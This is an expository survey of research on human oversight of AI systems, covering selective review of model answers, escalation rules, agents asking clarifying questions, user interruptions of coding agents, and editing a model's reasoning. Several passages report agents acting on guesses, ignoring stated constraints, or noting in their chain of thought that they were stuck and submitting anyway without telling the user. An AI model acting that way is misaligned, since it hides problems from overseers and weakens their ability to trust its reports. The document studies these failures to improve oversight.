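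A probe can detect some of the errors that a model makes confidently. It is a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity instead of its output. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing 20% of answers to financial questions for review. Methods based on the model's output caught 7–25% of the confident errors, while two kinds of probe caught 26–40%. A random 20% would catch about 20%, so some of the output-based methods were worse than random selection. Even the best probe missed most of these errors, and probes require access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models generally lack.

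### Learning from the reviewers

Every completed review also shows where the model can be trusted. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) applies this to medical records, where a model sorts a patient's treatments into successive courses. The system estimates its confidence from how physicians decided similar cases and how far they agreed. In simulation, reducing the remaining error to 5% took 28% less review than choosing cases by the model's self-reported confidence and 46% less than checking at random. Those figures imply that using self-reported confidence reduced review by only about a quarter compared with random checking.

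However, learning from reviews makes it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Reviewers mostly see difficult cases, so the model's record on those cases is not a fair sample of its work. Each update also changes the model slightly, so the old record may no longer apply. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a video shows a workplace hazard. The user of its system, CARE, sets a tolerance, for instance that at most 5% of final decisions may be wrong.

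When a reviewer decides a case, CARE learns the gap between that decision and the AI's prediction, then adjusts the AI's predictions and confidence on similar cases. For example, if the AI misjudged a pedestrian at one junction, CARE makes the AI's predictions at similar junctions more cautious.

To test the updated model fairly, CARE trains several copies of it, each on all but one part of the reviewed cases, and tests each copy on the part left out. Every review can therefore be used for both training and testing. CARE also weights the test cases to correct for some cases being more likely to be reviewed than others. In the simplest setting, a case that had a 10% chance of going to a reviewer counts ten times as much as one that was certain to go, because it also represents similar cases that nobody reviewed. When these chances change as the system is updated, CARE calculates the weights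 by replaying its log of past decisions with the cases in different orders.

The copies' mistakes then determine the confidence threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose there are 200 reviewed cases of equal weight and the tolerance is 5%. The proof requires CARE to use half the tolerance, which is 2.5%, or five cases. CARE accepts an answer only if the copies made no more than about five mistakes while being at least as confident as the answer. The threshold is higher where the copies disagree with the main model. A person checks every answer that falls below the threshold.

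Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the probability of a wrong final decision within the tolerance at every step, even if the AI's original confidence is badly calibrated. They assume that cases come independently from an unchanging source and that reviewers are always right. The guarantee covers only the average over all cases, so the error rate could be higher for some kinds of cases.

Across four datasets, CARE needed 25–81% fewer human queries than the comparison methods. On the workplace videos, with a tolerance of 5%, it sent 21.7% of the clips to a reviewer, compared with 57.1% for a method that set its threshold once and didn't learn from later reviews. In a driving test, CARE sent 43.8% of the first thousand cases to a reviewer and 25.6% of the last thousand, while the error rate of its own predictions fell from 13.1% to 8.6%. When deciding whether a robot should carry out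 an instruction, CARE still sent about half of the cases to a reviewer, compared with about 90% for the non-learning method.

These experiments used little live human review. The "human" answers were existing labels or, in the driving test, the results of a more detailed simulation. The experiments also used calculation shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover, and the average error rate exceeded the 5% tolerance for at least one of the eight hate-speech detectors tested, reaching as high as 5.31%. Reviewers' mistakes would probably matter more. In the driving test, CARE sent 26.6% of cases to the reviewer and made wrong decisions in 4.4% of all cases. If the reviewer had been wrong in a tenth of the cases they saw, the total error rate would have been about 7%, before counting the effect of learning from those mistakes.

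### Escalating before the answer is finished

CARE is used to decide what to do with a prediction after the AI has made it. When a model is writing a long solution, waiting until the end can waste effort on an attempt that was failing early on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes that a small model keep estimating its chance of success as it writes, and hand over to a stronger model when that chance drops too low. The same calculation could be used to decide when to hand over to a person.

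The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior probability and updates it as evidence arrives. The starting point is the small model's usual success rate. The evidence is how uncertain the model is about each piece of text it writes, compared with the pattern in past attempts that succeeded or failed. In its simplest version, the rule is to escalate at step t when the estimated chance of success is below

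q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Here q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the penalty for handing over, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, κ is the penalty for each further step, and T is the total number of steps. The small model should hand over sooner if the stronger model is reliable, if mistakes carry a large penalty, or if many steps remain.

Shaikh's simulation used q = 0.9, γ = 0.15, L = 1, κ = 0.002 and 40 steps, which puts the simple rule's threshold at 0.828 at the first step and 0.75 at the last. The small model starts with a 60% chance of success, which is below the threshold, so the simple rule escalated 62% of the tasks after a single step. It escalated too early because it left out the value of waiting for more evidence. A version that includes this value keeps the threshold below 0.1 until the last step, when it rises to 0.75. It escalated 40% of the tasks in total,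 against 68% for the simple rule, and was right more often (96.0% against 93.4%).

The test on real models was much narrower, with one pair of models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 coding tasks. The small model alone solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they wrote slightly less text than the small model would have written alone. Letting the small model finish every task before choosing which to hand over gave similar accuracy but took about 40% more text. But text from the larger model takes more computing to produce, so the savings in computing are smaller than the savings in text.

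The real test also left out the most interesting part of the theory, the version that accounts for the value of waiting. Of the small model's 97 failures, 43 were on tasks that the larger model also failed, so no way of choosing between the two models could have helped with those. A person might have solved some of them, but the person's time would raise γ and so lower the threshold, and the person would also have to make sense of a half-finished attempt.

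### When confidence is badly calibrated

The effect of bad calibration depends on how the system sets its threshold. If the system uses the model's confidence without adjusting it, overconfidence lets errors through. Shaikh simulated this by making some failing attempts look exactly like successful ones. When 30% of failing attempts looked successful, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks escalated also fell, from 47% to 37%, so someone tracking only escalations would have thought the system was improving.

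Shaikh also proves a limit on how much bad estimates can add to costs. At the threshold where escalating and continuing cost the same, the average extra cost per answer is at most L, the cost of a wrong answer, times the average gap between the estimated chance of success and the true chance given the same evidence. If a wrong answer costs $50 and the estimates are off by 10 percentage points on average, bad estimates add at most $5 per answer, which can easily be more than a review would have cost.

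If the system instead sets its threshold from reviewed cases, bad confidence scores mostly lead to extra reviews. On the workplace videos, Zhang and colleagues compared scores taken from the AI's predicted probabilities with the overconfident scores it gave when asked directly. With a tolerance of 2.5%, switching to the overconfident scores raised the share of clips that the non-learning method sent to reviewers by 28 percentage points. CARE's share barely changed, because it corrects the confidence scores as well as the predictions.

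Well-calibrated confidence scores may still not help a reviewer choose which answers to check. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use identical scores to prioritize answers. Scores can also rank answers fairly well despite poor calibration. Althoubi found this after training a method of combining confidence signals on Google's Gemma 3 models and applying it to Olmo 3 models. Its average calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a version trained on Olmo 3 itself. A company that replaces its model should therefore reset its threshold for human review, even if the old scoring method still seems to rank answers sensibly.

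Reviewers who see only the doubtful answers can't catch errors in the confident ones. The simplest remedy is probably to also send them a small random sample of the confident answers. If all 300 answers in such a sample are right, the error rate among confident answers is probably below 1%.

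## When agents ask for help and when people interrupt

Sampling finished answers works well enough when each answer is short. But an agent may take hundreds of actions before it finishes anything, and if one of the first was a mistake, it may have to redo most of the others. In long tasks, it therefore also matters when a person steps in, whether because the agent asked a question or because the person chose to interrupt.

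### What a late correction costs

Suppose an agent makes one mistake at a random step in a 20-step task, and has to redo that step and any steps it has done since. If a person checks the work only at the end, the agent has to redo between 1 and 20 steps, or 10.5 on average. If the person checks after every fifth step, the agent has to redo at most five steps, or 3 on average, but the person has to make four checks instead of one.

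Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on what they cost and how likely a fault is. Let N be the number of steps, m the number of steps between checks, C the cost of a check (measured in steps) and F the chance that the task contains a fault. If the person always spots the fault and the agent gets it right the second time, the average cost of checks and rework together is

CN/m + F(m + 1)/2

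This is lowest when m = √(2CN/F). If a check takes as much work as half a step and a fault is certain, the best spacing for 20 steps is about 4.5 steps, so checking every five steps is nearly ideal. If only one task in five contains a fault, the best spacing is ten steps. Checking every five steps then adds 2.6 steps' worth of work on average, the same as checking once at the end.

An agent can often redo work with less effort than a person needs to check it. If one check takes as much effort as ten of the agent's steps, the person should check only once, at the end, even when a fault is certain, and let the agent redo whatever is wrong. This only makes sense if the agent's actions can be undone, but most probably can. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, were irreversible.

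Redoing the work doesn't help if the agent lacks a fact that only the person knows, because the agent will repeat its wrong guess or replace it with another guess. A well-timed question is then better than any schedule of checks. If the missing fact first matters at step 3, asking one question at that point avoids any rework, while discovering the problem at the end means redoing 18 steps.

### Whether agents notice what they are missing

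*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask such questions, using 300 tasks. In half of them, the agent has to change the code of real software, and in the other half it has to answer a question by querying a database. Human experts introduced three to five gaps into the instructions and materials for each task. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. One task asks how many pit stops were "quick" without giving a time limit. Another asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

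The researchers chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing or searching. They kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions almost always failed it and at least one model usually solved it when given all the details. Most of the gaps become visible only once the work is under way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could look at the databases, but 11% when it had only the instructions. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions at the start.

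Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human who answers the questions. It compares each question with a list of the missing details. If the question asks specifically about one of them, the agent receives that detail. If the question is too broad or about something else, the agent receives only "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines recall, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that targeted a gap:

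Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions and fills four of five gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would reward agents for asking too many questions.

The next table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, both when it was given all the details and when it had to ask for them.

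| Model | Database, all details | Database, must ask | Software, all details | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These drops make the models look worse at asking questions than they were, because missing one gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in only 14% of attempts. It would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to Claude's result on the database tasks.

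The models' questions on those tasks differed in both number and quality:

| Model | Questions per task | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |

The two GPT models mostly didn't ask. In one case, GPT-5.4 needed a measure of stable economic conditions and used a database column that its instructions described as nonexistent. Gemini found far more gaps, but many of its questions were off target. Claude did best on the database tasks, but on the software tasks only 26.3% of its questions were on target, the lowest share of the four. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps with plausible defaults because they know so much about common programming practice.

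Agents also don't always ask for help when they notice a problem. Claude sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Because it didn't ask a question, a person would have known to step in only by reading the chain of thought.

Newer models do much better. By autumn 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' public ranking for the benchmark with a score of 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. In the original paper's combined results for both kinds of task, no model scored above 62% on tasks solved, recall, precision or Ask-F1. The paper's conclusion that no leading model is good at deciding when to ask is probably out of date.

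Good scores on the benchmark may not carry over to real workplaces, where people can be slow to answer, misunderstand the question or not know the answer. Every task's instructions also leave something out, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent avoids asking questions when its instructions are complete.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of a task, it gained up to one more point, based on the share of gaps it had asked about. An agent that found three of four gaps with ten questions would score 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.75 = 0.95. An agent that found four of five gaps with 50 questions would score −2.6, less than the zero it would get for asking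 nothing.

The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all rose. Training on database tasks also improved the questions the model asked on software tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about noticing gaps. But with only 30 test tasks of each kind, one extra success raises the share solved by more than three percentage points.

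The rewards also give little weight to a person's time. In a task with four gaps, a question is worth asking under this scheme if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. An agent that asked at that threshold would ask a person more than five useless questions for every useful one. A developer could raise the penalty for useless questions, but the right penalty depends on how busy the person is.

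### Several agents and one busy person

Deciding when to ask becomes harder when one person supervises several agents, since each question may delay the answer to another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically. In its running example, a manager supervises agents that each handle a purchase. One agent doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders or known only to the manager.

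In each period, an agent can search the records once or do work that doesn't depend on the missing detail. It can also send the manager a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

For a single agent that has finished all its other work, the best policy uses two thresholds, both of which are numbers of failed searches. One determines when the agent should ask. The other determines when it should give up searching after it has asked. While the question is waiting and the manager is unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

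q(η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the manager's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay, a is the chance that the manager is available in any period, and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the manager from answering and the agent from waiting an average of 1/a periods. Each failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the detail, so q falls.

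In one of the paper's examples, the records have a 60% chance of containing the detail, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The manager is available half the time. An answer and a period of delay each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. A successful search then avoids a penalty of 3, so searching is worthwhile while q, the chance that the next search succeeds, is above about 3.3%. This chance starts at 30%, drops to 4.3% after four failures and reaches 2.2% after five, so an agent that has already asked should stop searching after the fifth failure.

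When the agent should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the manager. If the cost is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If the cost is 8, it should ask after three failed searches, and if the cost is 60, after six. At a cost of 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would after asking, because finding the answer first avoids the whole cost of interrupting.

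An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer but would have to put it aside to search. In another of the paper's examples, adding one unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. A company that judges its agents by how rarely they ask questions could therefore make them less efficient.

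With several agents, the manager also has to decide whose question to answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each task separately always gives the best order. Suppose task A is urgent but its missing detail is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its detail probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, answering A first is very slightly better. Now add task C, which is the least urgent but can't proceed without the manager. The manager should then answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the manager free to help with C.

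The paper proposes a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% higher than that of the best possible policy. Its cost was 18–31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. A version that ignored competition for the manager's attention did almost as well in these small cases, but with 48 tasks the full policy's cost was about 12% lower.

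The researchers also tried the policies with four agents at a time running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. When searching was expensive, the full policy cost the same as the version that ignored competition if the human was always available, but saved 11% on average if the human was rarely available. The savings varied widely between the ten sets of tasks, but their average was similar to what the mathematical model had predicted.

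The human in this test was a script that always gave the right answer. More importantly, the theory assumes that an agent always knows when it is missing information and never acts on a guess. Many agents in HiL-Bench did not meet this assumption. The two thresholds are therefore useful for agents that already recognise gaps in their information, but could do little for an agent that fills those gaps without noticing.

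### When people step in without being asked

People can also interrupt an agent that hasn't asked for anything. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action in advance, but users can switch on automatic approval and interrupt when they see a problem. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that experienced users were more likely to approve actions automatically and also interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with about 750. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

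Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The experienced group is also unusual. The data came from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who got poor results from automatic approval may have stopped using the product before then.

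Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reasons on each side were different:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it something technical that it lacked | 32% |
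| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of Claude's stops were for the kind of problem that HiL-Bench tests. People interrupted Claude most often to supply something it lacked or had got wrong. Some of those interruptions were probably needed because Claude hadn't noticed a gap, but the counts can't show how many. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments.

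Among Anthropic employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Inattention alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in interventions. Better models, better instructions and product changes could all have contributed, and employees of an AI company are not typical users.

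Across the company's public API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The decline isn't surprising, since a long task has too many steps for anyone to approve individually, but it means that people are least involved in the tasks where an agent has the most opportunities to go wrong.

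Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, and that being able to see what an agent is doing and intervene matters more. The usage data fit this view, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in it because it sells agents. All the data come from Anthropic's models, and the findings about interruptions come from one product, used mostly for software. Programmers can test code and undo changes, which makes it easier to let an agent run. In medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, people may be slower to stop approving each step, or may get worse results when they do.

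### What expertise adds

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

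Claude rated each person's expertise in the task at hand, which is different from skill in programming. An accountant who has never used Python can still be an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notice when it mishandles a case. Claude took about five actions for each instruction from a novice and about 12 for each instruction from an expert.

Experts also did better when the work went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or repeated attempts, 15% of those led by experts ended in success verifiable from the record, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those led by novices. Of the novices' troubled sessions, 19% failed with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the type of task, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the person worked in software.

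Much of the benefit came from basic competence. Across all sessions, verified success rose from 15% for novices to 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Being a programmer made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

The ratings may exaggerate the value of expertise. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the person tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a session in which the person's corrections worked would tend to look both expert and successful. The result still fits the most common reason for interruptions, because someone who doesn't understand the task can't supply missing context or tell that an agent has misunderstood it.

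### How long people wait before stepping in

Usage data can't show whether a person interrupted at a good moment, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the decision of when to interrupt in a controlled experiment. The paper is about teaching, but its "student" was a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the human participants were correcting an AI's reasoning.

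The student model first solved a problem alone. A "teacher", either a person or another model, then read the student's chain of thought 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send a single message. Once the teacher sent it, the student continued from that point with the message in view. On 30 brain teasers, people stepped in 74% of the time, on average 74% of the way through the chain. Four newer models stepped in 94% of the time, on average 24% of the way through.

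The models often stepped in before they could tell whether the student needed help. On the six brain teasers that the student had solved alone, the models sent a message 72% of the time, compared with 37% for people. When the teachers could read the whole chain and see whether its answer was right before deciding whether to step in, the models never interrupted a correct solution. People still commented on 40% of correct solutions, to praise the student or point out a flawed step.

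Waiting for more information also made the models' help more effective. Across brain teasers, mathematics and debugging, 25.5% of their early messages turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% did the reverse. When the models saw everything first, they turned a right answer into a wrong one 1.2% of the time. Telling them to step in only if truly necessary didn't change the overall pattern.

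People also revealed the full solution less often, in 5.4% of their messages compared with 14.2% for the models. Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, which replayed 520 moments from real mathematics lessons, similarly found that models told only to tutor well tended to help too much. This is a fault when the goal is for a student to learn, but it may not be when someone just wants an AI's answer corrected.

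People's patience in this experiment is also a poor guide to how long they should wait before interrupting an agent. Letting a student struggle can help it learn, and waiting wastes little work when a solution is a few paragraphs long. The 50 participants were also judging puzzles that anyone can follow. If a person waited until 74% of the way through a 20-step task, an agent would have completed about 15 steps and might have to redo nearly all of them. The experiment does suggest that people won't interrupt at every doubtful line.

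Models seem to make opposite mistakes as agents and as teachers. As agents in HiL-Bench, they asked too few useful questions, and as teachers they offered help too soon. These mistakes may have a common cause, since in both cases the model acts on incomplete information instead of waiting or looking for more.

### Longer tasks

These decisions matter more as agents take on longer work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, Newsroom America reports. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

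The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the estimates of human time were all off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could become about two hours or nearly 12.

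A five-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long someone can leave an agent alone. A model may finish the task much faster or slower than a person would. More importantly, half of the attempts at that length fail. Anthropic compared METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with actual use of Claude Code, where turns at the 99.9th percentile lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic took this as a sign that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, but noted that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. People also have a good reason to hold back if they need the work to succeed more than half the time.

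The formula for spacing checks gives a rough estimate of how often a person should check longer tasks. Suppose that a task is as long as the model's time horizon, so the chance of failure is one half. Suppose also that every failure comes from one fault that a person would catch, that a check takes 15 minutes, and that redoing an hour's worth of work counts as much as an hour of the person's time. For a one-hour task, a single check at the end is best. For a 25-hour task, the person should check after about every five hours' worth of work, or about every 16 hours' worth if redoing the work counts only a tenth as much. The best number of checks grows with the square root of the task's length, so a task four times as long needs only twice as many.

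Evenly spaced checks make sense only if faults are equally likely and equally easy to see at every step. Misunderstandings and poor choices of method tend to come early, and all the later work depends on them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had already dropped their ambitious ideas by the end of the first day. A researcher who checked on them then could have sent them back to those ideas with five days left.

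## Getting a correction into the model's reasoning

A researcher who stepped in after that first day would still have had to get the agents to act on the advice. The agents had already responded to sound objections from their AI reviewers by adding caveats. Uptake, the u in the bookkeeping formula, is whether a model acts on a correction, and it depends partly on how the correction reaches the model.

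### Telling the model or changing the text

In the pencil problem, the first line of the model's solution is 14 × 12 = 148. If the user replies that the result should be 168, the model works from the question, its old solution and the new message. That text contains both 148 and 168, and two later lines rely on 148. This may be why models sometimes admit a mistake and then repeat it. If the user edits the line instead, the 148 is gone, and the user doesn't have to explain where the error was.

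Editing a solution can also fail to change how the model finishes it. A model continues the text it is given, so if it gets back the question and an unchanged first half of the solution, it is exactly as likely as before to write the same second half. One small edit may not change the text enough to prevent this. In preliminary experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that a model could be given a corrected step and still produce its old, wrong ending.

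Their method, Deep Interaction, therefore doesn't resume from the edited line. It turns the edited solution into a new prompt and starts again:

1. The person edits the model's solution as they would edit a document.
2. A program compares the two versions and divides the text into what came before the edit, the edit itself and what came after.
3. In the part before the edit, the program deletes filler such as "in this problem" and replaces numbers with neutral wording. Numbers that match the original solution could prompt the model to reproduce it.
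4. The program puts double asterisks around the edit to draw the model's attention to it.
5. It deletes everything after the edit except section headings, because later steps usually carry the error forward.
6. A second language model, the "reprompter", rewrites what is left as a short set of hints.
7. The original model receives the original question, numbers included, with these hints and solves the problem again.

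In one example, a string over pulleys connects two objects weighing 10 and 6 newtons. The model assumed that the objects weren't accelerating, got two different values for the tension in the string and averaged them to 8 newtons. The person deleted the averaging and wrote that the heavier object pulls the lighter one along, that both have the same acceleration, and that the net force of 4 newtons is shared between them according to their masses. The model then found the correct tension, 7.5 newtons, on its first attempt. Zhou and colleagues describe this edit as containing no computational hints, but it gives the net force and the method for dividing it, which is most of the solution. The model reached the right answer even though the rewritten prompt still contained the false assumption that the objects were at rest or moving at constant speed.

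Deep Interaction corrected far fewer errors without the clean-up in steps 3 to 5, which is the better argument for shortening the text. Zhou and colleagues also use a result from information theory to argue that removing redundant words helps the model, but this argument is weak because the result only shows that removing text can't add information.

### What editing gained over dialogue

The largest test used STEM20K, a set of 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, received up to four rounds of correction on each question it got wrong. In the expert version, the person correcting the model could also do some of the calculations.

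| Rounds of correction | Dialogue | Editing | Expert editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Up to 1 | 65.2% | 74.9% | 82.4% |
| Up to 2 | 72.9% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| Up to 3 | 78.7% | 81.5% | 89.6% |
| Up to 4 | 80.4% | 86.7% | 92.4% |

One round of editing repaired 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% for one round of dialogue. Dialogue then repaired a larger share of the remaining wrong answers in round two (22%, compared with 17% for editing) and round three (21%, compared with 11%). The later comparison isn't quite fair, because editing had probably already fixed the easier errors. Overall, one, two and three rounds of editing did slightly better than two, three and four rounds of dialogue, respectively, so editing saved about one round.

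Editing also used about 40% less text than dialogue, although the dialogue method sent the whole conversation again each time without compressing it. In a small user study, people took 28% less time per correction when editing and were more satisfied with the results.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the model got the targeted step right after a correction, which is close to u in the formula. They used one test for the three commercial models and another for the three open Qwen models.

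| Model | Uptake, dialogue | Uptake, editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 70.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 72.0% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.5% | 78.2% |

The smallest model gained the least, probably because it often couldn't finish the problem even from a good starting point. Both methods also worked poorly when the model had misread an image.

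Better uptake improves team accuracy less than readers might expect from these figures. In the earlier example of a model that is right 80% of the time, replacing u = 0.8 with Claude's two rates makes a difference of only about one percentage point in team accuracy. Most of the errors in that example go uncorrected because nobody reviews them or the reviewer doesn't find the fault.

### Trees, graphs and trigger phrases

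Deep Interaction shows the user a document, but a long chain of thought is tedious to read in that form. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a tree of topics instead. In their prototype, Hippo, a question about where to go for spring break might produce a branch for beach destinations, with quieter beaches below it. The user can add, edit or delete any part of the tree, or have the model regenerate it, and the model bases its final answer on the edited tree. Hovering over a sentence in the answer highlights the parts of the tree it came from.

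An early version stopped for confirmation at every part of the tree, and users quickly lost patience. The later version stops only where the model needs clarification or more context. In a study with 16 participants, people reported more control over the reasoning and more awareness of its assumptions than with a plain editable version. The tasks were decisions with trade-offs and no single right answer, so the study can't show whether the tree helps people fix mistakes.

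In *Vis-CoT*, Pather and Krasniqi (2025) turn the model's chain of reasoning into a graph that users can edit by cutting faulty steps and adding new premises. They report accuracy gains of up to 24 percentage points on tests including grade-school math. But they compared it with non-interactive methods, so the result doesn't separate the value of the graph from the value of having a person's help.

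A short phrase can also redirect a model without telling it anything about the problem. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) insert phrases that tend to prompt a particular kind of step. "Wait" usually leads to checking, "Alternatively" to a new approach and "Putting it together" to a summary. When the model is uncertain how to begin its next step, their program tries several phrases and lets the model write a step after each. It keeps the step that scores best on the model's confidence and on a measure of how much processing went into it.

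The main benefit was shorter reasoning. On mathematics and science tests, the models wrote 40–50% as much text with similar or better accuracy. A simpler version that inserted phrases in a fixed pattern did worse on hard questions. A program inserted the phrases, but a person could do the same, for instance by typing "Alternatively" when a model keeps pursuing an approach that isn't working. This takes less expertise than correcting a step, but it can't give the model a fact it lacks.

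### How much of the gain comes from editing

Zhou and colleagues also compared Deep Interaction with three other methods, all starting from 81.6% accuracy. By the fifth round, Deep Interaction reached 96.8% and Interactive Reasoning reached 96.1%. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, reached 90.6%. RCoT, in which a model works backwards from its answer to look for inconsistencies with the question, reached 87.3%.

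The gap between 90.6% and 96.8% mostly shows the value of outside information, because the two most accurate methods received corrections from outside and the other two didn't. That makes it poor evidence for editing. The fairer comparison is between the two methods that let users change the reasoning, where the lead was only 0.7 points. In the fourth round, Interactive Reasoning was 0.1 points ahead.

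Most of the outside information came from a program rather than from people. After testing 400 problems by hand, Zhou and colleagues built QAgent, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference solution and writes feedback. In terms of the formula, QAgent reviews every wrong answer, never disturbs a right one and nearly always supplies the right correction. The results therefore mainly test uptake. A student or an engineer without the reference solution would miss some errors and get some corrections wrong.

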